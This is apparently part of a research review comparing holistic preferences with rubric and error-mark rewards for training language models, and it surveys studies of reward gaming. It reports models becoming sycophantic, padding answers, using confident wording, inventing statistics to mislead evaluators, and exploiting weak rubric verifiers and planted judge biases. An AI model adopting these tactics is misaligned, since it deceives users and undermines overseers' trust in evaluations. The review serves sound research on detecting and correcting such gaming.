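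*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared rubrics with a reward model that had learned from choices, which Gunjal and colleagues did not do. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests and scored pairs of responses on every item from 0 to 100. The weighted average of these scores determined the winner, and a seven-billion-parameter model learned from the resulting pairs through DPO. The table shows average scores on IFEval, which tests requirements such as format, and on InFoBench, which has more open-ended requests.

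| Who chose the winner | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no further training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Large model without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Large model with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows are the closest comparison, because the same model did the judging with nearly the same prompt. Its choices made the trained model worse on both tests without a checklist and better with one. Checklists were also the only method to improve results on all five tests in the study, though not always by the most. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, the Skywork reward model beat checklists by a wide margin. The lead of checklists over reward models may therefore be greatest when a request contains specific requirements that a checklist can cover.

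These experiments test itemized rewards, not itemized human annotation. The reward models had learned from existing preference data, while the checklists relied on a large model's abilities. The comparison therefore does not show what a developer would gain by asking annotators to fill in checklists instead of choosing the better response.

The effect of annotation type is even harder to isolate in newer systems. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports 90.7 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models predict preferences, compared with 84.1 for the strongest open model that gives a single score. Its judge has 235 billion parameters, and some of the advantage may come from the judge's ability. *C2* (2026) derives helpful and misleading rubrics from 5,000 ordinary preference pairs, so it adds itemized criteria without collecting more labels. For a developer who already has many preference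 pairs, that could be cheaper than starting a new annotation project.

### What the same annotation time buys

Either method can be the better use of annotation time, depending on the task. For CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, who had already read two long answers, marking passages added only 9% to annotation time. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers needed less than half as long to choose between two legal documents as to score them with detailed rubrics. In that case, a developer with a fixed budget could collect more than twice as many judgments by asking for choices.

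The choices were also more accurate. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality, individual choices favored the better document 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. But the rubrics were long lists of points that lawyers had to check in one document at a time, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators saw two answers and marked only what stood out. The results may reflect these two ways of itemizing more than itemizing in general.

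*JudgmentBench* did not train any models on its labels. It notes that a lack of rubric scores and choices from the same experts on the same tasks had limited comparisons of the two, and it released 1,539 scores and 1,530 choices to make them possible. A useful experiment would have one group of annotators choose between responses and another mark errors for the same number of hours, then train otherwise identical models on the results. It would also need a third model trained on unguided rewrites, to show how much of any gain came from the annotators.

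## How do models game holistic choices?

A holistic choice does not record why one response won, so the reward model has to infer the reason from the text. It can lower its loss by using any feature that winning responses tend to share, and the policy then produces more of that feature, whether or not annotators cared about it.

### How length turns into reward

Suppose annotators care only about whether an answer is complete. If just one of two answers is complete, they choose it, and otherwise they pick at random. Now take 100 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one.

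| Which answer is complete? | Pairs | Long answer wins | Short answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the long one | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Only the short one | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both or neither | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The long answer wins 60% of the time, although no annotator cared about length. A reward model that recognized completeness perfectly would gain nothing from using length. But length is much easier to detect than completeness, and a reward model that detects only length minimizes its Bradley-Terry loss by scoring long answers log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, above short ones.

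Training the policy magnifies this difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for the ideal result when a policy has to raise its reward without moving too far from where it began:

new probability of a response = old probability × e^(β × reward) / constant

A larger β means stronger training, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5 to the power β. A policy that originally wrote long answers half the time will write them 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. The policy can also learn to pad its answers, which raises the reward without making annotators more likely to choose them.

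Shapira and colleagues prove that a behavior becomes more common when it correlates with high reward among the policy's own responses. If the policy almost never behaves that way to begin with, there is little to amplify.

### Length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length. They grouped responses of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to questions, average length grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained within the groups. The share was 27% for a set of dialogues and 53% for technical questions, though neither dataset used paid annotators' choices.

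The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the real reward model. The judges may have favored longer answers, but training on length must also have changed something else, because when the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time.

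*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In 2,500 pairs from the training data for a popular family of reward models, when only one response used lists or similar structure, it had won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers also had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

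The reward models agreed with people most about structure, so people seem to share some of the models' preference for lists. The models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time about jargon and vagueness. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples can produce a significant preference for a format even when they make up less than 1% of the data.

### Agreement with the user

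Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them when they need correction. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) compared pairs of responses on 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

That result doesn't show whether the users were right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last two rows below show, in percentage points, how much more often the chosen response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

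| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. It also depends on how the data was collected. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from members of the public on their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

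But a weak preference can matter after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the length example. A reward model that can't distinguish correct user claims from incorrect ones may also learn to reward agreement in general from examples where the user is right.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they compared 64 responses that agreed with the user to 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

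They suggest, but do not test, that the problem may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the mistake. Chatbot Arena works this way and has by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims, but it differs from the other datasets in many ways.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later.

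In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like a pairwise preference, such a rating is holistic and gives no reason, though it judges only one response. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It called this an early assessment and did not publish measurements of each change's effect. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

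Testing before the release did not stop it. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. That user test relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was likely to share the bias of the new reward. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments where users rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

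### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested both overall scores and error marking. One group of crowdworkers scored outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Another group answered yes or no to questions about ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers by four language models and human writers, and both groups saw them two at a time.

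The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller effects. Four kinds of error had no effect, but these were also the rarest. The estimates cover only errors that crowdworkers marked, so they don't measure the effect of errors that everyone missed.

Crowdworkers' general impressions also affected which errors they marked. As a check, the researchers included responses written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors and contradictions in these responses, even though being off topic does not make a statement false. They may have decided that a response was bad and then assumed it contained errors.

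In a second experiment, the researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if talking to a child, or to use complex, technical language. A separate group of crowdworkers confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 of the 1,500 outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

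| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious outputs as in assertive ones, but the researchers found them only half as often in cautious outputs as in assertive ones. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complexity had little effect on the crowdworkers' marks. The researchers' figures are rough because they rest on about 60 outputs per instruction and the researchers knew what they were testing.

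Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Confident wording was therefore associated with better results under both methods. The error markers were told to look facts up but still missed most of the errors. They were crowdworkers answering questions about whole responses, so professionals who mark exact spans might do better.

Crowdworkers who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that matched the errors more closely than those of people who only scored. This is some support for methods such as ESA, which ask for both.

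Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, the only model they tested that had been through full RLHF, was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. The models differed in other ways too, so they call this finding preliminary.

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji likewise found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Judging several qualities separately made language-model judges more accurate about facts, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments.

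### More convincing without being more correct

Training can also make errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In a second task, programming students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

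| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, choices from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, human judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Only the first reward came from pairwise choices, but the other two had a similar weakness: they also rewarded output that would pass a limited check. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

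The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on outputs from the trained models, so less effort does not explain the result.

The models had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the evaluators judged only whether an output was correct. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit, but they suggest doing so.

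### Noticing faults that nobody listed

A holistic judgment can still reflect a fault that no list includes. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025, and the only warning it reports from its review came from testers' general impressions. Similarly, people preferred the tutor's helpful question in Petukhova and Kochmar's data, though no label covered it. Holistic choices can capture such reactions before anyone has a name for them, and the reward model can learn from them if enough annotators notice the same thing.

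### How well corrections work

Once developers know about a bias, they can try to remove it. This is simplest when they only want to rank models. Chatbot Arena's ranking can include style in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + c × difference in style)

Fitting c together with each model's strength removes the estimated benefit of style from the strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking. The project, now called Arena, found that length mattered most. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone to the controls.

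*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) similarly estimates which answer a model judge would prefer if both were the same length. This adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena's voters may also favor longer answers, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the length bias is gone.

These corrections can also remove credit for real quality. In the length example, long answers were complete more often, so controlling for length would take away some of the credit they deserved. Arena gives a similar warning about tone, because answers with a positive tone may also be better.

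A developer can balance the training pairs so that longer and shorter responses win equally often. Singhal and colleagues found that this almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward on two datasets, but made the reward models less accurate.

| Dataset | Correlation with length, before | After balancing | Accuracy, before | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
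| Technical questions | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| Dialogues | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing. Some of the accuracy it lost may have depended on length bias, since preferring longer answers helps predict choices when the test pairs also favor them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated version of the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no real loss on a general benchmark. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy because the models had not favored those features more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) takes a gentler approach, training on ties chosen for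 their influence on how much the model relies on an irrelevant feature.

A developer can also subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest such penalty that would keep training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires a program that detects agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the program's errors.

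Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty on response length (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have missed the damage. Stated confidence likely rose partly because expressing uncertainty takes extra words.

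Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than shifted to another feature. They prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can show this, because the policy may write different responses. They recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in their responses. This test would still miss shifts toward features that weren't measured.

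## How do models game itemised scores?

An itemised score records why a response did well, but a policy can still exploit four weak points to raise the score without giving a better answer. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg.

| Weak point | Example |
|---|---|
| The judge misapplies an item | One item is "gives a time for a soft yolk." The answer says that the time depends on the yolk you want, and the judge accepts this. |
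| The list omits a fault | The answer gives the right times, then adds six paragraphs about hens. No item concerns padding. |
| The weights allow a bad trade | The answer gives a wrong time but earns more points for tips on peeling, cooling and storage than it loses. |
| A score that only subtracts gives no credit for merit | The answer is "It depends how you like it." It contains no error, so its score is perfect. |

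Most of the evidence comes from rubric rewards, where a verifier checks a response against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marks as met.

### Credit for missing content

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter policy in separate runs on medical and science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but only for evaluation. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both fields.

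The researchers tested the policy every 25 training steps and looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the verifier accepted but had rejected at the previous test. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

| Wrong share of new credits | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

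Part of this rise could happen without gaming, because a verifier's random mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits once real improvements run out. But the policy trained with the weak verifier also later got worse on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, which was not used in its training. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier finished at 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak verifier, so a larger policy does not solve the problem.

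The strong verifier may have made fewer mistakes than the table suggests. Measured against human experts' pass-or-fail labels, it was about as accurate as the individual panel members, so the panel may have been wrong in some of these cases.

The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer provided only some of them. In 35%, the answer only implied the required content, or made a claim without the explanation that the criterion asked for. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the specific point. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in almost the same proportions.

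In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied it, leaving the general statements. The verifier still gave credit 82% of the time when it was GPT-4o-mini and 70% when it was the newer GPT-5.4-mini. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the verifier gives credit to an answer that says only that guidelines differ between regions.

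In their remedy, the verifier gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score determines the credit. These checks are part of a larger method that also revises the rubric during training. Removing the checks lowered a four-billion-parameter policy's score by 1.2 points on the hard version of HealthBench. The full method scored 13.0 on that test, but a different training algorithm with an ordinary rubric reward scored 13.3. Each result comes from a single training run, so the benefit of the checks is uncertain.

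### Preferences planted in the judge

A judge may also reward a feature unrelated to the list. Natural biases are hard to study because several can act at once, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer by its rubric and another adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The policy learns from the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

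They trained a four-billion-parameter policy with four features on two kinds of task. The table shows the training step at which gaming began, which they defined as the point when the gap between the total and the rubric score was growing and the policy used the feature frequently.

| Planted preference | Instruction following | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
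| Blessing phrases | No gaming | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | No gaming |

How soon the policy began gaming a feature depended on how that feature related to real success early in training. In the first 60 steps, answers that praised themselves had about half the odds of success of those that didn't, and the policy took longest to exploit this preference. For particular words and blessing phrases, the odds were about the same with or without the feature, and gaming began much sooner. Similarly, a policy learns to write longer answers when length happens to accompany quality. But there were only six cases of gaming, and the features differed in other ways. For example, the policy struggled to produce the format even when the researchers asked for it directly.

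Gaming also reduced real performance. On the instruction-following test, training without a planted preference raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three gamed versions scored between 23.7 and 27.3. In medicine, training without a planted preference raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The version that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1, while the other two gamed versions scored slightly above the untrained policy.

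CHERRL is useful for testing ways to detect gaming. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from different stages of training without seeing the separate rubric scores. It detected gaming in all six cases, and its estimates of when gaming began were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The agent does not repair the reward, and the researchers tested it only on runs with one planted preference.

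### Leaving out criteria at random

Many rubrics contain general criteria such as "well organized." A policy can learn to earn credit for this on every prompt by opening each answer with a neat bulleted list. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the reward for such habits by omitting a random selection of criteria at each training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt against the same shortened list, so the scores remained comparable.

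They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to grade answers to separate test prompts. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for an eight-billion-parameter medical model peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The next table shows the percentage of rubric points that the stronger judge awarded. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

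| Field | Peak, full rubric | Late, full rubric | Late, 30% omitted | Late, 50% omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Omitting half the criteria improved the late scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It also reduced the share of criteria wrongly credited, from 40% to 37% in medicine and from 37% to 30% in science. Omission rates of 30 to 50% worked best overall. In medicine, omitting 60% gave a slightly lower late score than using the full rubric.

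The remedy slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In both fields, the full-rubric policy's peak score was higher than the late-training average at either omission rate, so a developer who can detect the peak would do better to stop there. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate when the peak occurs without a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measured how likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

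Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If two such criteria are each omitted independently 50% of the time, at least one remains 75% of the time. Keeping or omitting them as a pair reduces this to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that doing so improved results further. But random omission cannot correct a fault that no criterion covers.

### Faults outside the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested how strong judges apply an incomplete rubric. The three panel models compared the original policy's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the policy trained with the strong verifier. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The table gives the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

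| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The rubrics did little to discourage this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

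The judges without the rubric still rated a list of qualities before giving an overall score. Their instructions also told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. These instructions may have favored the original policy. No people compared the answers, and the researchers did not train another policy on rubrics with more penalties, so they could not show that the imbalance caused the decline.

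On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoiding faults. But the policy had trained on the other rubrics, so the smaller decline is not evidence that training on a more balanced list would help.

### Points that offset a serious mistake

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up scores for separate criteria causes much of this problem, even when the criteria are sensible. For example, two answers to a parent asking about a newborn with a fever might meet different parts of a rubric.

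| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get urgent care now | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Names possible causes | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 10 |

B wins without giving the most important advice. The first two criteria could instead form one group and the other three another, with a group's points awarded only if the answer meets everything in it. A would still get 8 points, but B would get only 7.

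The study's method, ProRubric, uses two to five such groups per prompt. A language model rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as a rule that an answer that delays urgent care loses all the group's points. The researchers trained policies with ProRubric and several alternatives, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each prompt's own detailed rubric. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table shows results for a four-billion-parameter policy.

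| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score, guided by the full list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while changing the weights or shortening the answers did almost nothing. One overall score from a judge who read the whole list worked about as well as ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that an overall judgment guided by a rubric did better than a fixed sum. Still, every rubric reward left the policy's answers far less appropriate than before training. Under ProRubric, points from one group can still make up for failure in another,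 and the answers were more than three times as long as before training.

Training the same policy to imitate good answers from the rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%.

The researchers also measured the incentive directly by editing answers from the untrained policy. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it. With ProRubric's failure clauses, the same recommendation lowered the reward by 5.8 points, so missing criteria and the summing of scores both seem to contribute to the problem.

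Grouping also makes the judge's task harder, because verifiers often give credit for a criterion with several requirements after finding only some of them. In science, where many criteria concern steps in a derivation, grouping the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten descriptions. Compared with combining criteria, splitting them may prevent wrong credits but allow more bad trades.

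The effect of adding up criteria also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. These scores come from model judges, which can disagree sharply. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained policy 1% of the time and the other preferred it 90% of the time.

### Answers with nothing to mark

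Rubrics that mainly reward content encourage long answers, but a penalty like MQM's, which only subtracts points, would probably encourage short, vague ones. Suppose a policy answers the egg question with "Boil it for six minutes for a runny yolk or eleven for a hard one, then cool it in a cold water." The extra "a" is a minor error, so the penalty is 1. "It depends how you like it" has a penalty of 0, so it is preferred. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to favour answers that say less.

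This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a policy on penalties alone, but some results fit it. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors and tended to be shorter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the untrained policy's answers as conservative. They did well on appropriateness but missed most of the requirements in the detailed rubrics.

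Translation scoring is partly protected against vague output, because annotators can mark any source content that a translation omits. For an open question, a developer could add a category for missing information, but annotators would have to decide what a good answer should have included, and they often disagree about omissions even in translation. A list of required content for each prompt would make that decision easier, but it would bring back the incentive to pad the answer.

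### Gaming translation metrics

Translation researchers have used MQM error marks to build automatic metrics, which developers use to train systems or choose between outputs. MetricX, for example, predicts a score from −25 to 0 on the MQM scale. Not every metric depends mainly on error marks. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that direct scores from 0 to 100 remain the most abundant training data.

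*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested MetricX using only the source and the translation, with no human reference. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese. MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. Both scores correspond to roughly two or three minor errors. A Chinese translation with added, invented content got −2.05.

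Training a policy on such a metric alone made these failures worse in some language directions, so much that the policy just repeated the source sentence. A human MQM annotator would notice these failures at once, so they come from the metric's imitation of the annotators, not from the MQM categories or weights. Liu and colleagues added two checks, one for whether the translation is in the right language and one for whether its words correspond to those in the source. With both checks in training, the policy's average score from Gemini 3 Flash rose from 57.3 to 67.0 across more than 1,400 language directions.

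Using a metric to choose among finished translations can also distort its scores. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, had a system produce 20 translations of each source text and used COMET to pick one. For English to Chinese, this raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. By an earlier estimate, a gain that large normally means people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 44.5 to 40.2. On a later test set with human scores, COMET also overrated the translations selected with it.

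Checking the result with another metric may not solve the problem, because the metrics are trained on similar data. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found that neural metrics overestimated quality compared with human ratings, even when a different neural metric was used to select the translations. People preferred translations selected with a group of metrics to those selected with a single one. The WMT organizers published automatic rankings for 2025 before the human results. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that these rankings may favor systems that use metrics to choose their output, and say that the human ranking would replace them.

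Metrics can disagree even when quality has not fallen. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes policies trained on BLEURT, a metric that does not use MQM data. BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese to English, but across the four language pairs studied, human judges consistently found that the new translations left out less of the meaning. Their judgments of overall accuracy were less consistent.

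Metrics that mark errors can be unreliable too. In *In the Blind* (2026), the number of errors that xCOMET marked in a translation correlated at only −0.14 with human quality scores, compared with −0.69 for the number that people marked. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, xCOMET marked up to 42 times too many errors. The human correlation is probably stronger partly because the same ESA annotators mark the errors and choose the score. Even so, a policy trained on xCOMET's marks would often correct errors that people don't see.

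### Model checklists and human error marks

The rubric experiments do not directly test human error annotation. Their judges are models that check an answer for particular things, while MQM annotators search the whole text for anything wrong. An MQM category such as "mistranslation" covers errors its designers never thought of, so a policy can't avoid a penalty just because nobody listed the specific mistake. MQM also gives no points for extra material, so padding cannot make up for a serious error.

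The closest equivalent in the medical rubrics is a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements." In Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis, criteria that required checking correctness carried only 3.6% of the weight. The policy met them slightly more often after training, even though the same panel, judging without the rubric, rated its factual correctness lower. The judges may have searched for errors less thoroughly when checking about 26 criteria at once, but the correctness criteria also applied only to some prompts.

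Human annotators can also overlook errors, especially when the wording is confident. A reward model trained on their error marks may also misapply what it learned, as MetricX did with the Korean translation. Experts who can recognize a fault protect against gaming only if they keep checking the policy's new outputs or the reward model learns to recognize the fault as well as they do.

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of annotation. It trained translation policies on a version of COMET that had learned from direct scores, and in three of four settings the reward rose while quality according to BLEURT fell. The same problem appeared with a version that had learned from MQM error marks. But this compares error marks with overall scores rather than with choices, and the training data differed in other ways. According to *Extrinsic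 Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022), the MQM version of COMET learns from direct scores, including more recent ones, before it learns from error marks.

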